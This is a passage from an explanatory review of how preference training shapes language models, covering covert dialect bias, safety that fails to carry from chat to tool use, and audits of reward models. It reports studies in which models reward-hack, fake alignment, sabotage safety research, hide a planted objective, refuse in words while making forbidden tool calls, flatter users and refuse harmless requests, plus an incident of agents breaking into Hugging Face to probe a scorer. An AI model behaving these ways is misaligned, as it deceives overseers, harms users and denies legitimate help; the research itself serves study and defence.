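Later studies found the same kind of bias in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model from the GPT-4 generation. All three had been trained to be helpful and harmless. The models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. When they rated each tweet alone, they gave mainstream English higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. Most of these differences were small or moderate, and the one for determination was negligible.

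When the models saw both versions of a tweet together, the differences generally grew. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. This may be partly because two texts with the same meaning differ in little except dialect. Some of the traits, such as being articulate or sophisticated, also come close to describing formal writing, so a lower rating on them need not reflect a stereotype about the writer. Side-by-side rating is still a realistic test, because an employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare them.

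Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect increased the bias in two of the three models in the side-by-side test. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found much more positive stereotypes when race was explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any text in the dialect, while the later study kept the tweet and added a label. The label may have drawn attention to the dialect without making the model more careful about race. When tweets were rated alone, naming the dialect reduced the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, so the effect of a label seems to depend on the task.

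The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the mainstream version. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets alone, but widened it for others. Results were mixed when the model rated tweets together. Prompting models to be fair sometimes worked better but was less reliable.

The bias also extends beyond American dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models on judgements relevant to housing. All ten associated African American Language and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. The models associated each dialect with its own cluster of stereotypes rather than treating all non-standard dialects alike.

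These newer studies show that current training methods have not removed covert bias. None of them compares a model before and after preference training, so they do not show whether those methods increased or reduced it.

### Reading "black" as a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version that had been through Meta's post-training, and found that covert bias rose sharply. Their test for covert bias, which they call implicit bias, resembles the word-association tests that psychologists use with people. They asked the model to pair words such as "wallet" and "revolver" with "black" or "white". In the matching explicit test, they asked how far the model agreed that black is related to revolver and white to wallet.

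| Test | Unbiased result | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the biased statement | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative, guilty or weapon word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues propose that post-training made the model less likely to read "black" as a race when the context leaves this open. If the model reads the word as a colour, the prompt doesn't activate its learned caution about race. Two variations on the test fit this explanation. When the researchers specified in the prompt that the words were colours, the result was 93.6%, almost the same as before. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, it fell to 38.5%, which means the model leaned slightly against the stereotype.

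The researchers looked for the mechanism inside the smaller Llama 3 8B using activation patching, which copies a model's internal activity from one prompt into another. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from a word-association prompt into a prompt that asked whether a hidden word meant race or colour. In the post-trained model, this raised the probability of "colour" relative to "race" by 0.188 on average, compared with 0.189 for activations from prompts that were explicitly about colours. In the base model, the activations favoured neither answer strongly. Activations for racial names pushed the post-trained model strongly towards "race", so it could still represent race when the context was clear.

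If the model is biased because it does not register race, restoring the racial meaning should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white". The rate of biased pairings in the post-trained 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of the words as racial, which lowered the rate to 42.4%. The change worked best in the early layers, which presumably determine what the words mean. Explicit bias fell as well, so restoring the racial meaning did not bring back overt prejudice.

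The fine-tuning is weaker evidence for the mechanism than its larger effect suggests. One of its examples explains that Black and white employees experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias, so the training may have taught caution about discrimination as well as the racial meaning of the words. Replacing the activations avoids this problem. But all these experiments used the 8B model, which still showed explicit bias 61.1% of the time after Meta's post-training. They therefore tested an explanation for the contrast between low explicit and high implicit bias on a model that largely lacks that contrast. Some versions of the fine-tuned model also became evasive, giving no answer in about 17% of cases where the context supplied one.

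The 91.4% may not measure racial bias at all. If the model represents "black" as a colour, it may be repeating the word's old associations with darkness, mourning and crime. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That is a reasonable standard for text that people will read, since a reader cannot inspect the model's activations. It is less useful for predicting how the model treats Black people, and the result with names suggests the opposite of what the 91.4% would suggest.

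### Isolating preference training

The rise in the word-association test also does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Meta's post-training combines several methods, including supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and any of them could have changed how the model interprets an ambiguous word.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by doing the preference training themselves. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, using three methods separately: DPO; ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model; and RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. They measured covert bias with matched-guise probing on tweets, as Hofmann and colleagues had done.

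The base model associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits more strongly with African American Language, and neutral traits more strongly with mainstream English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Overt associations changed more, although the researchers could measure them only roughly because there are few words for racial groups to test. The covert pattern also stayed largely intact when the researchers trained for three passes through the data instead of one, switched to either of two other preference datasets, started from a Mistral model, or trained on comparisons that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American Language. The associations changed even less when supervised fine-tuning came before DPO.

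On texts with matching meanings, DPO without prior fine-tuning raised the average association with African American Language by 0.175. The rise was similar for every trait, with a standard deviation of 0.031, so the balance between positive and negative traits hardly changed. For example, "brilliant" and "lazy" both became roughly 19% more probable after African American Language, relative to mainstream English.

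The RLOO experiment used one of the 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested. That model was 5 points less accurate on African American Language and scored machine-translated dialect lower than mainstream text, yet training with it left the policy's stereotypes about speakers largely unchanged. At least in an experiment of this size, a reward model's bias against text in a dialect seems fairly separate from the policy's bias against the people who speak it.

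| Study | Models compared | Indirect cue | Overt bias after training | Covert bias after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Dialect | Much lower | No significant change |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, before and after Meta's post-training | The words "black" and "white" | Much lower | Much higher |
| Barnhart and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, before and after their own preference training | Dialect | Changed somewhat | Little change |

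One of the two Llama studies found a large change and the other did not, which could be due to differences in model size, training or the test used. Barnhart and colleagues used a smaller model and trained only a small set of added weights, which may limit how much the model's associations can change. Meta's training was much more extensive.

The choice of test probably matters most. Barnhart and colleagues also tested Llama 3 Instruct, the version that Meta had post-trained. On tweets with matching meanings, it came closest of their models to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, though they do not regard it as unbiased, because it linked nearly all traits, good and bad, more strongly with mainstream English. Sun and colleagues found that the 8B version of Llama 3 Instruct made biased word pairings 97.3% of the time. What appears to be the same model therefore looked relatively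 even-handed in one covert test and extremely biased in the other. A tweet in African American Language is not ambiguous in the way that "black" is, between a colour and a race, so the proposed mechanism may not apply to it.

The three studies support the claim that overt bias can fall a great deal while covert bias does not. The evidence that covert bias grows is narrower, since it comes from one family of models and one pair of ambiguous words. The studies do not establish that RLHF causes this growth. Running both covert tests after each stage of one model's training would show whether it does, and this is feasible with open models that have published checkpoints.

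### From associations to decisions

A biased association matters most if it changes what happens to someone. The hypothetical trials and job matching come closest to showing this, because the models did more than choose adjectives. But their only information about each person was a tweet. A real job application would include qualifications and experience, which might greatly reduce dialect's influence on the outcome. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are artificial, but warn that companies already use AI in hiring, including to analyse applicants' social media posts.

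Small average differences can still have large effects when few applicants are accepted. Suppose two equally qualified groups receive scores with the same bell-shaped spread, but one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. A cut-off that accepts 10% of the higher-scoring group accepts only 5.7% of the other. If ranking applicants side by side also widens the gap in scores, as Kondapally and colleagues found for ratings of tweets, a test that scores each person alone would underestimate the disparity.

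A word-association score can also mislead in the opposite direction. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, someone who saw only the 91.4% result would expect the model to treat people called DeShawn worse than people called Jake, but the associations leaned the other way when the test used names. Anthropic's earlier experiment on decisions about students also found that a model could discriminate in favour of Black students when its instructions mentioned race. Whether a model notices race therefore seems to affect the direction of the bias as well as its size, and a single association test cannot capture this.

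The dialect evidence is more relevant to ordinary use, since people reveal their dialect whenever they write, but it rests heavily on one set of 2,019 tweets with matched translations. The studies by Hofmann, Kondapally, Barnhart and their respective colleagues all used this set, which also makes up most of the human-written texts in the study by Mire and colleagues. Agreement between these studies is good evidence that the bias appears across models, but weaker evidence that it appears in other kinds of writing, such as job applications, which few people write the way they write tweets.

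A more direct test would take complete applications, write each in both dialects with help from speakers of each, and compare how often the model accepts each version, alone and in a ranked list. This would measure decisions instead of adjectives and come closer to the counterfactual definition of fairness than swapping a name does. Results could differ between job applications, rental enquiries and requests for medical advice, so a developer would need to repeat the test for each use.

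## Why safe behaviour in chat may not carry over to other settings

The effects of safety training, like the results of a fairness test, may not carry over from one use of a model to another. The formula for the ideal policy does not reflect this, because it reweights the answers to every prompt as though the reward model had scored answers to every prompt. In practice, developers train one network on a sample of prompts. Its behaviour on other prompts depends on what it generalised from the sample, and the reward model did not score its answers to those prompts during training.

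Suppose every harmful request in the training data is a chat message. One network might learn to avoid helping people cause harm, while another learns to write a refusal whenever a chat message asks for something harmful. Both answer every training prompt the same way, so they earn the same reward. They differ only when someone connects them to a tool, such as one that sends money. Adding a few training prompts with tools might barely help. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and one prompt in a thousand involves a tool, a network that gets all the tool prompts wrong and the rest right still earns 99.9% of the available reward. Casper and colleagues class this kind of failure in new situations as fundamental.

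Models also pick up cues that nobody meant to teach. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) documents this in several leading models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. The model could evidently do the sum, so something about the form of the question probably triggered a habit of contradicting the user. In the open model Tülu 3, whose training data is public, the researchers traced many such failures to patterns in the supervised fine-tuning examples. Many of these habits survived the later reinforcement learning.

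### Making a behaviour rarer without removing the ability

Preference training usually leaves a model's abilities in place and changes how likely it is to use them in response to particular prompts. A model trained to refuse to write a computer virus in chat may therefore still write one in another setting, whereas a model that never learned how could not write one in any setting. Suppose that before this training, a model is as likely to help with a harmful task as to refuse it, both in chat and when using tools. If training divides the odds of helping by 1,000 in chat but only by 2 with tools, the model will help about 0.1% of the time in chat and 33% of the time with tools. Someone who tested it only in chat would see it refuse almost every time.

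A small change of format can bring back a behaviour that training seemed to have removed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow fault spreads to unrelated behaviour, such as giving malicious advice. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat, and misaligned answers to standard test questions almost disappeared. When they asked for the answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the coding data, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

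In these experiments, later safety training removed most of the problem, but mixing the good and bad data from the start mostly concealed it. With 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when it had to use the Python format. Both approaches used supervised fine-tuning, so the results illustrate how training can confine a behaviour to certain contexts but don't measure how often RLHF does this.

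People who want harmful answers look for the prompts on which safety training is weakest. Their success rate can be much higher than the model's failure rate in ordinary chat, however low that failure rate is.

### Chat-based safety training after reward hacking

The most direct test of RLHF itself comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they were open to these cheats. Earning reward by cheating instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

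The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned, and tried to sabotage safety research.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The researchers call this context-dependent misalignment. RLHF did not cause the original problem, and it improved the model's behaviour in chat-like settings. But a developer who tested only chat would have wrongly concluded that the training had solved the problem.

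Three remedies worked: preventing the model from learning to cheat, using a wider variety of prompts in the RLHF safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but the wider misalignment does not follow. This is plausibly because cheating teaches the model to act like an untrustworthy assistant in general only when it goes against instructions.

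The experiment does not establish how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them. Attempts to repeat it with open models have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned, for example in a test where it could frame a colleague for misconduct. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny report that *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

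Inoculation can also leave a trigger for misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt describing the model as behaving this way. When they used the same prompt in later tests on other subjects, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, or 21.6% when the training answers had come from a different model. This is a reason to test inoculated models with instructions like those used in training, which a standard chat test would omit.

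### Written refusals and tool calls

Safety can also fail to transfer in models that nobody has deliberately misaligned. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was an ordinary chat message, and another gave the model tools for tasks such as changing a grade or making a bank transfer. They used fixed rules to classify tool calls as unsafe, for example when a required approval was missing. The last three columns of the table include only requests that the model had refused in chat.

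| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all system prompts | Unsafe tool call, neutral system prompt | Unsafe tool call, with safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often. Command R had a low rate of unsafe calls because it rarely called a tool at all. It did so for only 11% of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

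The two versions of a request differed in wording as well as in the presence of tools, because the tool versions named the tools to use. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether this difference in wording matters in six leading models from February 2026. Some prompts named the tools and others described only the goal. In five of the six models, this made no significant difference to how often the model attempted a forbidden tool call.

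With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden tool calls in 80% of cases, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Most of this advantage came from not using tools at all. In conversations where they used at least one tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the cases where it refused in writing.

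That last figure needs care because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the refusal in the model's final message, after it had finished using tools. A model that opened a file, saw that it contained private data and then declined to share it would count as having refused in words but acted anyway, even though opening the file is a lesser fault than sending the data to someone. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by looking at single turns. In its tests of open models, 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn.

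The models may still recognise the harm in such cases. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with tools retain much of their internal information about whether a request is harmful, but turn it into refusal differently. Gupta and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and found that it was weaker with tools in four of their five models. Weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model. The pattern therefore explains part of the failure, but strengthening it is a crude remedy because it worked mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

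None of these studies isolates the effect of RLHF, because they tested finished models that had been through several kinds of training. Real incidents are also hard to attribute to RLHF. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This does not show which stage of training was responsible.

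### Safety under further training

Safe behaviour may also have to survive later training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied this with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted the simulated users from Williams and colleagues so that half of the users in each setting were susceptible, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. They measured how much more harmfully each model came to treat susceptible users than the others.

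| Setting | Sign that a user is susceptible | Correlation between model size and targeted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | The prompt describes the user as vulnerable | −0.84 |
| General advice chatbot | The user writes as if seeking approval | +0.81 |
| Political questions | The user seems set in their views | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapy chatbots but more harmful in the other two settings. To find out why, the researchers gradually made the general advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The results came close to those of the original therapy setting only when the researchers also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting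 subtle signs that someone wants approval.

The reversal was in the effect of model size, although the paper's title attributes it to safety training. The researchers tested safety training separately only in the therapy setting, where they compared two 7-billion-parameter base models with their chat versions. The base models became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm. This is good evidence that safety training can protect a model during later training. Whether it can also make later misalignment worse in another setting is still untested.

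The protection probably exists because the models trained only on their own answers, so a harmful answer had to appear before the reward could reinforce it. Each run produced about 1,500 answers to susceptible users. If safety training had reduced harmful encouragement to 1 in 10,000 answers, there would be an 86% chance that a run contained none. If the rate were 1 in 100, harmful encouragement would appear about 15 times and training could amplify it. A model that almost never agrees with a false belief is hard to make sycophantic for the same reason.

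It is hard to tell in advance which models have this protection. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters began with no measurable difference in how they treated the two groups of users, yet the 4-billion-parameter model ended up treating susceptible users worse than even the two smallest Qwen models did. Most of the safety benchmarks also failed to predict the outcome. A sycophancy test predicted it well in the general advice setting, with a correlation of −0.87, but not in the therapy setting. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the users were simulated, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current assistants.

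### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests. A user who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a computer program, but Llama 2 refused, saying it could not help with harming living things. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain that harmful training prompts also contain harmless wording, which models can learn to treat as a reason to refuse, as well as the harmful wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that stock refusal statements in the training data also contribute significantly to false refusals.

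The reward can produce the same result without any misleading wording. Suppose answering a harmless request scores 1, refusing any request scores 0, and answering a harmful request scores −10. A model that can't tell which requests are harmful scores highest by refusing whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 11. If a tenth of the prompts that mention killing are harmful, the model will refuse every prompt that mentions killing, and nine in ten of those refusals will be mistakes. Reducing the penalty would lead to more harmful answers, so it is better to train the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones until it can tell them apart.

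Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that have a similar structure, while OR-Bench uses borderline prompts that resemble unsafe requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran both benchmarks on 21 open models and also measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts.

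| Model | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.9% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |

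Across the 21 models, the two kinds of error had a correlation of only −0.03. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely made either, while Airavata, an Indian model, often made both. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety. But with so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction could still exist. The result also doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that making a model refuse toxic prompts more strongly can also make it refuse more harmless prompts that resemble them.

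Al Hasan and Biswas describe these tendencies as stable within each family of models, but Llama's false refusals on OR-Bench fell by two-thirds between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Most of the models date from before 2025, so the table is a poor guide to typical rates in 2026. False refusals still occurred in newer systems. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request, apparently because it involved words such as "invoice" and "voucher". They used an automated search for prompts that cause false refusals and kept 75 for each model. All 75 caused false refusals in Sonnet 4.5 and in GPT-5.1, compared with only 13% in Gemini 3 and 1% in Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search looked for failures, these percentages are not rates for everyday use, but they suggest that some current models are much less prone to the problem than others.

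False refusals are also more common for prompts that mention some groups than for prompts that mention others. On ToxiGen, a dataset of harmful and harmless statements about different groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. But the refusal rate depends heavily on the kind of text, and Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia.

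Protection against harmful prompts was uneven as well. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9% of the harmful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety data contains more examples about race and religion than about disability, though they could not check this. Their refusal figures are more reliable than their figures for unsafe answers, because their two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on which answers were unsafe (0.36). Unlike covert racial bias, these refusals occur when a prompt names a group, so a developer can find many of them by comparing refusal rates between groups.

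### Broader data, written principles and reasoning

A defender of preference training can reply that these failures come from training that was too narrow. The Anthropic experiment supports this, since more varied RLHF safety prompts worked where chat-like prompts alone had not. Some transfer can occur even when the training data contains no tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* tested this in a pilot study by fine-tuning models on written refusals. In three combinations of model and training method, this reduced harmful tool calls while leaving harmless ones largely intact. Other models had worse results, and two of them stopped using tools even for harmless requests. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences between models could partly be due to chance.

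More safety data doesn't always help. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour in privacy, safety or gender equality increased misalignment in the same area in all four models tested. After privacy training, Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of the privacy questions. The effect was mostly confined to the area of the training data, so a general safety test could easily miss it.

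Training on written principles aims to teach a model the reason for a behaviour, which should apply in situations the examples don't cover. Anthropic's work on sycophancy is encouraging. Claude models trained this way on conversations about relationships also became less sycophantic about other personal matters, but Anthropic tested this only in chat and did not isolate the cause.

A model can also learn to endorse a principle without generalising from it as intended. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to express this view and kept to it when challenged. But the training did not prevent wider misalignment when the model later learned to cheat, as an inoculation prompt might have. Its misalignment scores then ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models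 that had not seen the documents.

The model already associated cheating with bad behaviour, and the documents had to overcome that association. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link cheating with unrelated ethical views, later training did bring out those views. They also cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, which found that the effects of earlier training on alignment material often did not last through post-training. Principles may work better when the model practises applying them. Another 2026 study they cite, by Khursheed and colleagues, found that adding synthetic documents to chat examples based on a written constitution did not improve alignment.

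Asking a model to reason about the rules before it answers has clearer benefits. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work by Guan and colleagues in which explicit reasoning about safety improved refusals. Dubiński and colleagues found that including reasoning in the training data reduced, but did not eliminate, the misalignment that inoculation prompts can trigger.

Reasoning helps only if the model acts on its conclusions. Cartagena and Teixeira examined 254 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a forbidden tool call. In 222 of them, the model had first identified the danger in its reasoning. In a similar case, the model recognised an attempt to manipulate it and decided to follow good security practice. It then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if necessary. The count is approximate because the researchers sorted the cases by keyword, and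 it excludes cases where reasoning prevented a forbidden call.

In that case the access controls blocked the calls. In the wider experiment, blocking forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how often the six models attempted them. But with a neutral system prompt, the share of conversations in which the models revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points when forbidden calls were blocked.

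## Whether the failures can be detected

Access controls can block a forbidden tool call even when nobody knows that the model tends to attempt one, but they don't prevent flattery, invented evidence or biased recommendations. Developers have to find these faults before they can correct them, and can look for them in the preference data and the reward model, in the finished model's behaviour, or in its internal activity.

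### Pairs of answers that differ in one feature

Testing the reward model can expose a fault before anyone trains a policy on it. The usual test compares the scores the model gives to answers that differ in one respect. Shapira and colleagues did this for agreement, using 64 agreeing and 64 factual answers to each prompt, but the two sets could also differ in style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to remove such differences. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to take that feature out. Both versions had been rewritten, so the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out.

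The study covered length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with three human judgements per pair of answers. Four reward models trained on the same public comparisons disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. On list formatting they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because both people and the models preferred lists. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, but AI judges such as GPT-4o chose them 75% to 85% of the time. With 100 questions per feature, each model's rate has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so only the larger gaps are reliable.

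Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the comparisons used in training. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. An auditor reading the data could dismiss this slight imbalance, yet the reward models favoured jargon much more often than people did. Further training on examples that penalised the five features lowered the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

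Controlled pairs can only detect a bias that someone has thought to test.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found a way to search for failures without a hypothesis. They had each of ten public reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

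Two reward models from the same developer scored words very differently. The one built on Gemma put "love" near the top, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" higher. The Gemma model put slurs and words for violence near the bottom, but also the word "blacks". The Llama model gave "homosexuals" one of the lowest scores in its vocabulary, among fragments of computer code.

For a human comparison, the researchers used a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd of more than 7,000 topics, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, but that is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that evaluators reject, so the reward model learns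 to penalise the words themselves.

A search over short phrases supports this explanation. Phrases containing "Jews" were among the lowest-scoring answers both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A reward model that had learned hostility should have scored them highly as answers to the second question, so this one seems to have learned to avoid the word. Avoidance can also do harm, for instance if a model avoids mentioning a group when the user asks about it.

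It is uncertain how much these scores affect a trained policy. The ideal policy reweights answers that the reference model already gives, and few models would call any group of people the greatest thing ever. The low scores matter if they carry over to ordinary paragraphs, and there are far too many of those to check them all.

### Biases that the comparisons do not contain

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used 54 versions of the question and standard psychological word lists. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships.

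To trace the difference to the underlying language models, the researchers used the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. If training turns a model π₁ into a model π₂, the reward must have been

r(x,y) = β·log(π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Any two language models therefore define a reward that would turn one into the other. The raw formula exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. A word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of almost zero. A word that rises from 10% to 30% has a log ratio of only 1.1 but a weighted score of 0.22. By this measure, the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model favoured "freedom" over "love" in all 21 pairings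 that they tried.

They then trained their own reward models from both base models, using identical comparisons. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset most of the gap. Even after that many, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.

An audit of the preference data would miss this kind of inherited bias, because the comparisons were the same for every model. Similarly, training on OLMo 3's DPO data increased the model's agreement with users, although a search of the data found almost no flattery. Scoring one-word answers can reveal an inherited difference, such as a preference for freedom over love, but someone still has to decide whether that difference is a fault.

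### Paired prompts and longer conversations

Behavioural tests examine the model that people will use. To test for sycophancy, researchers often ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time when the question is neutral and 60% of the time when the user suggests a wrong answer. The suggestion accounts for 20 points of error, and the model makes the other 20 points of error anyway. Without the neutral version, a tester could not tell sycophancy from ignorance. The same design can reveal covert bias if the two prompts differ in dialect instead of opinion.

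Most such tests stop after one reply, but models can become more agreeable as a conversation continues. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users had pushed back. Longer conversations vary too much to be covered by a fixed set of prompts, so developers increasingly have another language model converse with the one being tested.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports how well such agents find faults. One agent wrote tests for a fault that researchers had described to it. In 88% of runs, its test correctly distinguished models with the fault from models without it, and most of the failures involved subtle or rare faults. Another agent held hundreds of conversations without looking for a particular fault and produced many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read. This process uncovered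 7 of the 10 faults that researchers had planted.

### An audit for a hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the planted fault most directly relevant to RLHF. The researchers trained a model to do whatever flawed reward models rate highly, then trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without being told its aim, and three found it.

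This is encouraging, because a model whose objective is to score highly with its reward model could behave well whenever good behaviour is rewarded, and would be hard to identify from its answers alone. But with only three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Repeating the exercise with the same teams can't narrow that range, because they have already learned the answer.

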